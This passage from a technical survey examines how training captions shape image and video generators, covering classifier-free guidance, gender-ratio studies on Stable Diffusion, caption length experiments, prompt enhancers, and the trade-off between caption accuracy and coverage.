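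Real samplers only approximate this formula, so the table indicates only a direction. The formula applies the power $w$ to finished pictures, whereas a sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference, which the hospital example can illustrate. Suppose a noisy clip is equally likely to end up showing a man or a woman, and the chance of the caption "a doctor" is 0.8 if it shows a man and 0.4 if it shows a woman. The formula averages the cubes of these chances, (0.512 + 0.064) / 2 = 0.288. Guidance instead cubes the average chance, 0.6, which gives 0.216. It therefore weights such clips differently from the formula, which affects every later step.

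*What does guidance do?* (2024) cites an example by Bradley and Nakkiran, using only bell-shaped distributions, in which guided sampling provably misses the idealised target. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived exact results for a richer model, in which guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster of pictures and also pulls samples towards one central picture, but only up to a limit.

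### Mention and omission

A captioner decides which details to include as well as how to word them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* that details a caption omits remain in the pixels, but the generator has no text to associate with them during training, so no wording reliably controls them.

When captions omit a detail, the generator fills it in by default, adding it as often as it appears in training clips with the same caption. Suppose half the clips captioned "a doctor" show a stethoscope, but no caption mentions one. The prompt "a doctor" will then produce a stethoscope half the time, and adding "without a stethoscope" will have no dependable effect. Similarly, few *VidaForge* captions mention slight camera shake, so it becomes part of how ordinary generated clips look.

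If the captioner instead mentions every visible stethoscope, users can control whether one appears, but the default changes too. Only clips without stethoscopes are now captioned simply "a doctor", so a user who types those words gets a doctor without one. Captions of several lengths soften this effect. If the short caption reads "a doctor" whether or not a stethoscope is visible, that prompt still produces doctors both with and without stethoscopes, and the generator still learns the word "stethoscope" from the long captions.

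Work on personalisation provides a small direct test of mention and omission with still images. Personalisation means fine-tuning a generator on a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, paired with a rare token that comes to stand for it. Kim, Park and Rhee (2024), in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*, compared four kinds of training caption:

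| What the caption contained | What the rare token came to include |
|---|---|
| The subject's class only ("a [token] dog") | The subject, often with its background or nearby objects |
| The class, plus names of the other things in the picture | Mostly the subject |
| The class, plus names and detailed descriptions of the other things | The subject, often more cleanly |
| All of this, plus a detailed description of the subject | Less of the subject, because its described details attached to other words |

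With the barest caption, a potted plant that stood beside the subject in every training photograph could appear in new pictures of the subject. Naming the plant let the network associate it with other words instead. In the last row, the same process worked against the user, because describing the subject's own features separated them from the token. The comparison of all four caption types relies on sample pictures, and fine-tuning on a handful of photographs is very different from training on millions of clips. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with the formula, in which words become associated with whatever regularly accompanies them and isn't named separately.

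A generator's defaults for details the prompt leaves open can be narrower than anyone intends. *MineTheGap* (2025) automatically searches for prompts that expose these narrow defaults in image generators. For the prompts it found, including some for the recent generator Qwen-Image, 15 images from different random starting points often covered only a small part of what the prompt allowed. The search targeted bad cases, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show whether it comes from captions, sampling or the network itself.

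### A test on Stable Diffusion

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared what a generator produced with what its captions and images would predict. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now historical systems, trained on alt-text rather than machine-written captions. For 62 occupations they generated 500 images from each of four gender-neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, using CLIP to label apparent gender. If $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated images and $T$ the percentage among the training images, amplification in percentage points is

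$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

In the paper's example, women make up 25% of engineers in training images and 10% in generated ones, so $A$ is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations depended heavily on which texts the researchers compared (figures for version 1.4):

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompts against any captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
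| Neutral prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Neutral prompts against the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used verbatim as prompts | 0.68 |
| Verbatim captions, counting only those without gender words | 2.05 |

Much of the apparent amplification arose because captions mentioned gender selectively. Captions stated gender 59.5% of the time, and more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, they stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 mechanics, 30 of them women, about 10 women and 49 men would have captions without gender words. A neutral prompt resembles those captions, so an ideal generator would show about 16% women. Compared with the 30% in the full set, that would look like amplification, even though the generator had reproduced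 its data correctly.

The 0.68 figure makes the generator look somewhat better than it is, because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic", and the generator matched the stated gender 98.41% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a fairer measure, and still a small fraction of 12.57. Some amplification remained even with verbatim captions, for which Seshadri and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the true average was zero. They also couldn't separate the effect of the text encoder, which came from CLIP and brought associations from training data that OpenAI has not published.

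Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The formula predicts such differences, because the output for each phrase should resemble the clips whose captions are similar to it. But Seshadri and colleagues observed one existing generator and did not retrain it with different captions. To test whether captions cause the change, researchers have to train generators on the same images with different text, as Brack and colleagues later did for gender.

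*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 2,000 social categories. The researchers labelled the apparent gender of people throughout LAION-400M, a dataset of web images with alt-text, and measured how often each category word appeared with images of women or of men. A straight-line fit from these rates explained about 64% of the variation in gender ratios across categories in Stable Diffusion's output. The counts included captions that state gender, so selective mention may account for part of the remaining 36%. The researchers themselves suggest non-linear effects, amplification by the model and indirect associations, in which a word picks up a gender skew from words that often appear near it.

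### When captions always state gender

In LAION, captions mention gender more than half the time. Suppose a captioner always writes "male doctor" or "female doctor". Users can then control the doctor's gender almost completely by using either phrase, but "doctor" never appears in training without a gender. For the prompt "doctor", $q(c)$ is therefore zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the training data no longer determine what the generator should produce.

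The gender shown then depends on how the network generalises. The text encoder turns "a doctor" into vectors that probably lie near those for "male doctor" and "female doctor". If the network treats the prompt as halfway between the two, it might show men and women about equally often. If the encoder learned from its own training text to place "doctor" closer to "male doctor", the generator might show mostly men, even if its training clips were perfectly balanced. Indirect associations like those Girrbach and colleagues describe could also contribute, for instance if captions for other clips mention a "doctor's coat" mainly on men. Guidance would then exaggerate any resulting imbalance.

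An enhancer rewrites many users' prompts before they reach the generator. If it imitates these captions, it has to write "male" or "female" even though the user didn't specify either. In the system built by Chen, Deng and colleagues, a language model infers plausible details that the request leaves open. If it chose "male doctor" for 80% of requests for a doctor, about 80% of the generated doctors would be men, whatever the training set contained. So when every caption states gender, the enhancer sets the default instead of the training images. Developers may prefer this because they can change an enhancer without retraining the generator, but they then have to check what it writes.

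They could also give the plain word a defined meaning by removing the gender word at random from, say, one caption in five. Male and female doctors would then be equally likely to be captioned "a doctor", and by the formula the generator would match the training set's 50% when prompted with that phrase.

### Sampling settings change the ratio too

Seshadri and colleagues asked how far a generator departs from its training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) later found that changing only the sampling settings can make a trained generator reproduce a bias more or less strongly than it appears in the data. They trained image models on deliberately skewed data, including handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit shared a background colour. The usual colour appeared less often than in the training data with weak guidance and few denoising steps,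 and more often with stronger guidance.

Roos and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and kept rising with more steps after a measure of image quality had levelled off. They suspect that coarse steps introduce numerical errors that sometimes push a sample towards rarer images. Adding fresh noise during sampling also had an effect, but only at the stage when the model determines the feature in question.

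Kim, Kim and colleagues measured gender ratios for 33 occupations at five guidance weights on each of three image generators. On FLUX.2, the share of women for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between weights of 1 and 5. Ratios also drifted when the weight changed in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at the default weight with other researchers' methods. A developer who used captions to obtain a particular ratio would probably also find that it changed with the guidance weight.

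On FLUX.2, stronger guidance amplified the majority gender for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but for only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the generators' output without a prompt, which leans female. Guidance exaggerates the ways a prompt's output differs from that baseline. If women make up 60% of the people generated without a prompt and 55% of those generated for an occupation without guidance, the prompt makes women slightly less likely than the baseline. By the idealised formula, a guidance weight of 3 then lowers their share to about 45%, turning a female majority into a male one. The result for "a doctor" can therefore depend on people in the training set who have nothing to do with medicine.

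Guidance can favor one outcome even when the prompt leaves two about equally likely. Pfrommer and colleagues picked prompts for which the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B split almost equally between two outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, one outcome became more common, usually the one their theory predicted, though some variety remained even at high guidance weights. A skew of this kind can therefore arise without any bias from the captioner.

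These sampling experiments all used still images. Video generators commonly use the same denoising and guidance, so their ratios probably shift too, though perhaps by a different amount, and those ratios cover movement and camera work as well as people. Any comparison of two captioners, for images or video, has to keep the sampler fixed. Roos and colleagues suggest that sampling with very many steps comes closest to the distribution a model has learned. Also using a guidance weight of 1 and prompts worded like the training captions would approach the formula's conditions, but few users see outputs made that way.

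## Descriptive habits in length, detail and phrasing

In the hospital example, the captioner's wording depended on who was on screen. Captioners also have descriptive habits, which are regularities that have nothing to do with the clip, such as opening every caption with "The video shows" or always writing about 100 words.

Bayes' rule makes a simple prediction about habits. Let $h$ be the habit and $c$ the rest of the caption, and suppose the captioner applies $h$ with the same probability $q(h)$ to every clip, whatever else it writes. Then

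$$p(x\mid c,h)=\frac{p(x)\,q(c\mid x)\,q(h)}{q(c)\,q(h)}=p(x\mid c)$$

The habit cancels out in prompts that share it, so it causes problems only in prompts that lack it. If every training caption opens with "The video shows", a prompt without those words matches no training caption. The formula then divides zero by zero, as it did for "doctor" when every caption stated a gender, and the result depends on how the network generalises.

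### The warning in the DALL-E 3 paper

Betker and colleagues kept some human-written text in training because of habits like these. In their simplest example, a generator trained on captions that all begin with a space will not work properly on prompts that don't. They expect the same problem with regularities in letter case, punctuation and length, and with a tendency to start captions with "a" or "an". The synthetic captions printed in their paper are all in lower case.

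A person checking captions one at a time would rarely notice these habits, because they only become visible across many captions. In *I can't believe there's no images!*, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) trained captioners on sentences invented by language models. Sentences from OpenAI's model Curie were 23 times more likely than human-written captions to contain the word "opens", as in "a living room that opens onto the balcony". Curie also wrote "cellphone" where people mostly wrote "cell phone". The captioner trained on Curie's sentences scored 69.0 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, while one trained on sentences from another language model, GPT-J, scored 78.9. The researchers attributed the difference to style. The experiment is evidence of how easily such habits go unnoticed, but only indirect evidence about video generators, because the trained models produced text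 rather than pictures.

The human-written captions in DALL-E 3's training data vary naturally in length, punctuation and letter case. They make up 5% of the captions, or about 50 million in a training run of a billion examples, which is probably enough for a network to learn that a prompt may begin with a capital letter. Betker and colleagues never trained a model on synthetic captions alone, so they didn't measure the effect of including the human-written ones. Alt-text is also an odd stand-in for prompts, since few users type anything like "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

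Developers can also forbid a habit in the captioner's instructions, but this works only for habits that somebody has noticed. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) told their captioner not to start a description with "The image". But two of the three long captions they print from their strongest captioner include a sentence about mood that begins "The scene". In one, the scene is "tranquil", and in the other it "exudes intensity and action".

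### Dense captions and short prompts

Researchers have tested caption length more directly than any other descriptive habit. Brack and colleagues further trained several copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1, an image generator, on the same million images in the same order, changing only the captions. The images came from a part of LAION selected for high aesthetic scores. Each copy went through them four times, or about 2,000 steps at a batch size of 2,048. OpenAI's caption experiments ran for 500,000 steps, but the shorter runs let Brack's team try many more kinds of caption.

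One copy kept the original alt-text. Three others used dense captions from increasingly capable VLMs: LLaVA-Next 7B, LLaVA-Next 34B and InternVL2 76B. The dense captions were only about 60 words long because the generator's CLIP encoder accepts at most 77 tokens.

The test prompts varied in length too. According to the project page for *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, the team took 1,085 short prompts from two existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o expand each one to three greater lengths, giving 4,340 prompts. The longest version of "A yellow book and a red vase", for example, adds an embossed leather cover, a polished table and a blurred library. The team generated ten images for each prompt and scored them with PickScore, a model that predicts which image people would prefer for a prompt, and with a separate aesthetic classifier. They measured variety by how different the images for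 one prompt looked from each other.

InternVL2's captions improved prompt following at every prompt length. The weaker captioners had mixed effects. On the shortest prompts, the model copies trained on LLaVA-Next captions followed the text less well than they had before the extra training, and less well than the copy trained on alt-text. Brack and colleagues also found more false details in the LLaVA captions, so caption length may not be the only reason for the decline.

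Less expectedly, the copy trained on alt-text produced the best-looking images overall, although every copy had trained on the same pictures. The gap was widest on the shortest prompts, for which the copy trained on InternVL2 captions often drew plain grey backgrounds. Its ten images for a prompt such as "fog rolling into New York City" also resembled each other more than the alt-text copy's did.

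The researchers suggest that a generator trained on exhaustive captions makes the most generic choice for anything a prompt leaves out. The stethoscope example suggests why that choice might be an empty background. If a captioner describes every background that has something in it, only pictures with bare backgrounds have captions that don't mention one. The prompt "a baby penguin" then resembles the caption of a penguin in front of nothing, so a grey backdrop is the correct response. On this account, a caption's length reflects the picture as well as the captioner's habits. But InternVL2 wrote captions of very regular length, so short ones were rare whatever the picture showed. The generator may instead have been responding to an unfamiliar kind of text, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

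Brack and colleagues propose that the general loss of visual appeal occurs because a small network can learn only so much. In their account, noisy captions do little to help the network predict the picture, so it improves most by learning what attractive pictures have in common, whereas with rich captions it improves more by linking words to objects. A larger generator should then lose less visual appeal, but they tested only this one architecture.

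Newer image generators show signs of similar narrowness. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training sets for an image classifier. When the prompt was only a class name, classifiers trained on the newer generators' images did worse on real photographs, even though those generators follow prompts better. The researchers trace this partly to newer models producing a narrow range of attractive images. They used a low guidance weight of 2, so strong guidance is unlikely to be the whole cause. Prompts made from detailed captions of real photographs improved the classifiers, which would be consistent with the generators having been trained on dense captions. But the 13 models also differ in architecture, training images and fine-tuning, so the trend only suggests that captions play a part.

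### Varying length and wording

If uniform captions cause the problem, more varied ones should reduce it. Brack and colleagues first raised the captioner's temperature setting, which makes less likely words come up more often. At a temperature of 1.5, the captions varied more but stayed accurate. The generator trained on them made slightly better-looking and more varied images, and followed prompts as well as before.

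Changing the caption length helped more. The team trained copies of the generator on InternVL2 captions with target lengths of 5, 20, 40 and 60 words, and one copy on captions of random length. The copy trained on 5-word captions made images about as attractive as those from the alt-text copy, but it handled complex prompts poorly. The 60-word copy followed prompts well but made blander images. Training on random lengths largely removed this trade-off. The random-length copy had the best PickScores, recovered much of the lost visual appeal on the shortest prompts, and lost less variety than the copies trained on long captions.

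A second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, makes the ranking a little less clear. Its VQA-Score uses a VLM's answers to estimate whether an image matches its prompt.

| Training captions | VQA-Score |
|---|---|
| Original alt-text | 0.602 |
| 60 words | 0.658 |
| Random length, same caption on every pass | 0.650 |
| Random length, new caption on every pass | 0.655 |

All three sets of machine-written captions clearly beat alt-text, but their scores lie within 0.01 of each other, and each comes from a single training run. Giving each image a new caption on every pass scored slightly higher here than reusing the same one, although it had made prompt following worse on the team's own prompts. The order of the last three rows is therefore probably noise. Too much variety in style can also hurt, since captions written in the voices of invented personas, such as a poet or a chef, reduced prompt following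 on both tests.

The project page recommends random lengths of 5 to 50 words. Video developers already do something similar. *VidaForge*, for example, has four versions of every caption. No comparable experiment has trained video generators on the same clips with captions of different fixed lengths, but short prompts may well make videos bland in an additional way, by reducing movement. The generator that Ju and colleagues tested produced only about half as much movement from short prompts as from dense ones.

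### Long captions only

For their image generator i1, Zeng and colleagues instead recommend training only on long captions and rewriting every prompt. In the GenEval comparison described earlier, rewriting raised their long-caption model's score from 0.17 to 0.73. Long prompts also hurt the model trained only on short captions, whose score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 when the team repeated each prompt 20 times.

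A developer who can't rely on a prompt enhancer might prefer a mixture of caption lengths. With 20% long captions, the score on short prompts stayed at 0.47, while the score on rewritten prompts rose from 0.60 to 0.67. The mixture gave about half the benefit of long captions with no loss on short prompts, at least on this benchmark.

The disagreement with Brack and colleagues is smaller than it looks. GenEval does not measure variety or visual appeal, which dense captions harmed most in the earlier study. The models also had different starting points. Stable Diffusion 1.1 had already been trained extensively on short alt-text before its copies were trained on dense captions, which may be why the InternVL2 copy still followed short prompts well. The models in the i1 comparison were trained from scratch and, in the extreme case, never on short captions.

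Zeng and colleagues compared five Qwen captioners: Qwen2-VL 2B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, and Qwen3-VL 2B, 4B and 30B-A3B. The images came from ImageNet-22K, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The choice of captioner substantially affected results on two benchmarks of general prompt following. It made little difference on a third benchmark, which tests drawing long passages of text, but none of the generators could do this well because few of the photographs contain much writing.

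The researchers present this as a test of caption quality and chose the largest captioner for i1. But the five captioners presumably differ in accuracy, thoroughness, length and phrasing, and any of these could explain why one generator is better than another. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of descriptive habits. To isolate that effect, researchers have to keep the content of the captions nearly constant and change only the model that writes them.

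### The same clips with a different caption writer

Jia and colleagues did this for video in the experiment with Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3 described earlier. Qwen3.5-397B wrote a dense caption for each of 54,000 short clips. Two models then each rewrote every caption into the same six parts. One was Qwen3.5-397B again, following a prompt. The other was a smaller Qwen model that the team had trained as a prompt enhancer. This smaller model also rewrote the test prompts for all four fine-tuned copies.

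StoryEval, one of the three benchmarks, measures how many of the events in a prompt occur in the video. GPT-5.5 judged each video three times, and an event counted only if all three judgements agreed. The table also includes the generators before any fine-tuning.

| Text given to the generator | Writer of the fine-tuning captions | Wan2.2 (%) | LTX-2.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | No fine-tuning | 45.9 | 29.1 |
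| Official enhancer's rewrite | No fine-tuning | 47.5 | 53.7 |
| New enhancer's rewrite | No fine-tuning | 64.6 | 53.1 |
| New enhancer's rewrite | Separately prompted model | 67.6 | 54.0 |
| New enhancer's rewrite | New enhancer | 69.2 | 55.4 |

The last two rows differ only in which model wrote the captions. Having the same model write both captions and prompts added 1.6 points for Wan2.2 and 1.4 for LTX-2.3. The gains were 1.12 and 0.92 points on VBench-2.0, a broad benchmark of video quality that includes physics and common sense, and 0.30 and 0.65 on T2V-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects, attributes and actions.

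To check that the captions really differed in the expected way, Jia and colleagues compared each set with the enhancer's rewrites of the benchmark prompts. They used a language model to turn every text into a vector, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two collections. In outline,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar{k}(X,X)+\bar{k}(Y,Y)-2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

where $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between a text from $X$ and a text from $Y$. If both collections follow the same distribution, the result is zero on average. With text lengths matched, the distance was 0.0764 for the separately prompted model's captions and 0.0682 for the enhancer's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0069 to 0.0094, so the enhancer's captions are measurably closer to the prompts. Most of the distance remains, however, probably because the benchmark prompts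 are about different things from the training clips, which no change of style can alter.

The paper divides the remaining mismatch into four kinds: the choice of details, their organisation, the level of detail, and the phrasing. One of its examples is a five-second clip in which three boys try to take a football from a man in a residential street and fall over. The captions differ in ways that illustrate all four:

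| Kind of mismatch | Separately prompted model | Enhancer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of details | Identifies the clip as live-action footage | Leaves this out |
| Organisation | Mentions the wide, static shot in the dense caption | Mentions it in the short caption |
| Level of detail | Lists each boy's clothes when describing the main subject | Treats the boys as a group and gives the directions they come from |
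| Phrasing | "Wide, static shot." | "The camera maintains a wide, static shot throughout the sequence." |

In place of the live-action label, the enhancer wrote "The visual presentation stays focused on the described subjects and actions." The paper's sample captions for a cooking pot and a pie crust use exactly the same sentence for the style part, which makes it a clear example of a habit. According to the formula, the sentence should be harmless as long as the enhancer also adds it to users' prompts. A generator trained on the other copy's captions would not have learned to handle it, because those captions have something specific in that position.

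### How much to read into one point

A gain of 0.3 to 1.6 points is small compared with the other differences in the StoryEval results. Replacing Wan2.2's official enhancer with the new one added 17.1 points without retraining, and LTX-2.3's official enhancer added 24.6 points over users' own prompts. When the schema and underlying facts are the same, the remaining habits seem to matter much less than whether the prompt has been expanded well.

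The effect may not be reliable. All six comparisons favour the matched writer, but they come from only two pairs of fine-tuned generators, because Jia and colleagues ran each configuration once. Making nine videos per prompt averages out random variation in sampling but not in training. On T2V-CompBench, though, both generators improved by about two points at showing attributes that change over time and by about 1.8 points at spatial relationships. Chance alone would be less likely to produce such similar gains in the same two skills. The researchers don't claim that the smaller text distance explains the gains.

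However, the experiment compared captions from two very similar Qwen3.5 models. The larger had supplied the smaller one's training examples, and both worked from the same dense captions. Captioners from different companies, describing the clips independently, would probably differ more. The fine-tuning was also brief, at 844 updates, and the generators had already been trained on other captions. Descriptive habits could have a larger effect over a full training run, but nobody has measured this for video.

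### Whether a prompt enhancer hides the habits

One could object that none of this reaches users. If an enhancer rewrites every prompt to look like a training caption, the generator never receives a short or oddly phrased one, and the mismatch disappears. The results from i1 support this view, as does recent work on video. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WanPE*, describe an enhancer built for Alibaba's generator Wan3.0, which makes videos of up to 30 seconds. They define the ideal rewrite $y$ of a request $r$ as

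$$p^*(y\mid r)=\frac{p_{\text{cap}}(y)\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ satisfies }r]}{Z(r)}$$

where $p_{\text{cap}}(y)$ is the distribution of captions written from real videos, and $Z(r)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the text meets every requirement in the request and 0 otherwise. The ideal enhancer thus picks a caption at random from those that would satisfy the user.

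To approximate this, the team captioned about a million real clips and had GPT-5.4 invent a plausible user request for each caption, guided by human-written examples. They then trained the enhancer to turn each request back into its caption. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same requests but used expanded prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro as the targets. Film professionals compared the resulting videos in pairs without knowing which method had made them. A method's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, with half credit when both videos were good.

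| Text given to Wan3.0 | Preference score |
|---|---|
| User's request | 23.05 |
| Gemini's expansion | 39.49 |
| Enhancer trained on Gemini's expansions | 35.17 |
| Enhancer trained on captions | 49.86 |

An enhancer that imitates captions helps a great deal, but only part of the gain comes from style. Captions of real films also describe shots that a professional planned, whereas Gemini had to invent its shots. When GPT-5.4 reworded the finished enhancer's output into the formats of two other generators, LTX-2.5 and MiniMax-H3, experts still preferred the results to those from the generators' own enhancers. Close agreement in phrasing can hardly explain that preference, so better content probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

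A prompt enhancer that rewrites user prompts to match the distribution of training captions also reproduces the captioner's habits at the rate they occur. If 80% of the captions that fit "a woman wheels a bicycle across a square" include a sentence about the mood, 80% of the ideal rewrites will too, and someone who wanted an ordinary square will usually get a melancholy or peaceful one. The enhancer removes the mismatch between prompts and captions by giving the generator only text in the captioner's style, so the user's own wording affects the video only through the rewrite.

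This can pull a rewrite away from the request. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check how well each rewrite preserved what the user had asked for. The first version of their enhancer, trained only on captions, scored 75.5 out of 100, against 90.7 for Gemini's own expansions. Gemini may favour its own writing, but the team evidently thought the problem was real, because they added reinforcement learning that rewarded fidelity to the request. That raised the score to 97.6, and experts also preferred the resulting videos. An enhancer can therefore learn to respect a request while still writing like a captioner, but it doesn't do so automatically.

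Longer prompts may also reduce variety. Ruan and Hsiao (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, report that images from recent generators become more alike as prompts grow longer, even when the prompts leave much of the picture unspecified. Short prompts gave repetitive images in the experiment with dense captions, so lengthening them may replace one kind of sameness with another. An enhancer can compensate by writing a different expansion each time, but the variety of the results then depends on how much the expansions differ.

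Users of many commercial video systems can't avoid the enhancer. Zhu and colleagues report that it is built into Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.5 and other services, so even researchers testing these generators can submit only the original request. Developers can't easily replace an enhancer either. In the method of Jia and colleagues, they must rewrite all the fine-tuning captions with the new enhancer and train the generator on them again.

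## Errors and omissions

False captions harm a video generator differently from captions that are true but incomplete. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 clips of robins and 3,000 of sparrows. One captioner writes "a robin" for only 200 of the robins and "a small bird" for every other clip. Its captions omit a lot, but every clip captioned "a robin" shows a robin, so an ideal generator trained on them would draw a robin whenever a user asked for one. Another captioner writes "a robin" for all 1,000 robins and, by mistake, for 1,000 of the sparrows. Half the clips with that caption show sparrows, so an ideal generator trained on them would draw a sparrow half the time when a user asked for a robin.

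An omission thus leaves the generator with fewer examples, which matters most for rare subjects, while a false statement changes what the generator learns a word to mean. Guidance can correct some of this, because the second captioner is still three times as likely to write "a robin" for a robin as for a sparrow. By the idealised formula, a guidance weight of 3 turns even odds into 9:1 in favour of robins. But guidance cannot help if a captioner uses "left" and "right" at random, because there is then no correlation between the words and the video to amplify.

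False statements in captions can also teach a generator to discount the text. *AnyGameRenderer* (2026) describes a video model that turns footage of crude coloured shapes into finished game scenes. Its developers generated the captions automatically and left the errors in so that the model would learn which characters exist from the input footage instead of the caption. They report that the model rarely adds a character that appears only in the caption. This is useful for a model that has input footage, but an ordinary text-to-video generator has none, so it would follow prompts less well.

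### Two faults in DALL-E 3

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI report that the image generator DALL-E 3 was quite unreliable at following phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". They attribute this to the captioner, which was itself unreliable at stating where objects were. One of their failed prompts described a park with a golden retriever on the left and a tabby cat on the right.

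The captioner's other fault was inventing or omitting specific names. Given a botanical drawing of a flower, it often made up a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed in the picture. With birds, it either made up the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 was therefore unreliable when users asked for a particular species, and the paper shows a failed attempt at the plant *Arum dioscoridis*. Betker and colleagues expected a better captioner to improve the generator.

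These are OpenAI's own diagnoses, and it did not report a controlled test, which would require training a second generator on the same images with corrected positions or species names. The species diagnosis is easier to believe, because a wrong name in a caption directly links that name to the wrong plant. Errors in object placement have other possible causes. In the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment, machine-written captions nearly tripled the score for position, but it remained the lowest of all the skills tested. Captions clearly affect placement, but that experiment can't separate the effects of the captioner's mistakes, its omissions and the limits of the network. Betker and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 3's misspelt lettering came from the text encoder, which processes whole words and not letters, rather than from the captions.

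### Whether current generators still have them

Current image generators are much better at simple placement. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 generators on 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, one from the camera's viewpoint and the other from the viewpoint of an object in the scene. For example, the left hand of a man facing the camera is on the right of the picture. The table gives the share of images that place the object correctly for the simplest prompts, which position one object relative to another.

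| Generator | Camera's viewpoint (%) | Object's viewpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 94.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 90.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 87.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 81.8 | 44.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The best systems, including OpenAI's own, have mostly overcome DALL-E 3's fault in its original form, but a harder version remains. When the prompt described positions from an object's viewpoint, and the object's left was the picture's right, the 22 generators placed things correctly only 18.8% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% when the prompt described the same layouts from the camera's viewpoint.

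Captioning conventions may contribute to this, although Gu and colleagues did not test captions. *CodecCap* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing dense video captions, uses a captioner instructed to give directions in screen coordinates rather than from the subject's point of view. These captions are accurate, but a generator trained on them would see few examples of "his left" meaning the right of the picture.

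In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) gave four commercial image generators 48 especially hard prompts. The two best systems lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted geometry.

The most relevant measurement for species comes from *TaxaAdapter* (2026), which tested an older generator, FLUX.1-dev, on 500 species using prompts that described each one's appearance in detail. The images showed the right species 11.69% of the time, compared with 61.36% for the paper's own system, which adds features learned from pictures of organisms. This suggests that, at least for a 2024 model, a detailed description works much less well than having learned what a species looks like.

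### Accuracy against coverage

In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) varied errors and omissions in captions separately. Precision here means how much of a caption is true, and recall how much of the picture it covers. The generators they used are now outdated, but few studies have controlled captions this closely.

They started from 8,012 photographs with human-written captions, one main caption for each photograph and others for individual regions. To raise recall, they added one, two or three regional captions to the main one, which increased the average number of nouns from 12.3 to 35.2. To lower precision, they had a language model, Llama 2, rewrite some sentences with changed details or reshuffled words. They then fine-tuned the image generator PixArt-α on each of 20 combinations and tested it on T2I-CompBench, which checks colours, shapes, textures and relations between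 objects. The table shows six combinations, with the score for spatial relations listed separately.

| Sentences left unaltered | Overall, main caption only | Overall, three regions added | Spatial, main caption only | Spatial, three regions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 | 0.124 | 0.185 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 | 0.151 | 0.199 |

A generator trained on short, accurate captions scored 0.320, while one trained on captions nearly three times as rich in nouns, but with every sentence altered, scored 0.300. Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than detail. The robin example suggests that this is because false statements, unlike omissions, distort a word's meaning. Extra detail also helped less as captions became more accurate, adding 0.062 to the score when every sentence was altered and 0.028 when none was.

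The spatial scores don't fit this conclusion, because the long altered captions (0.173) did better than the short accurate ones (0.151). Altered sentences were usually still mostly true, so many of the statements about position may have survived the rewriting. But the result suggests that omission was a large part of the problem for placement, and a developer in OpenAI's position might have gained as much from captions that mentioned positions more often as from more accurate ones. The general ranking of precision over recall also depends on the ranges tested, because there is no common scale for comparing a false sentence with a missing one.

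Cheng and colleagues then captioned 118,000 photographs with three VLMs and fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on each set of captions. They estimated the captions' accuracy with an automatic check.

| Captioner | Things named per caption | Estimated accuracy | Stable Diffusion 2.1 score | Stable Diffusion XL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.90 | 0.911 | 0.384 | 0.365 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.12 | 0.931 | 0.377 | 0.338 |
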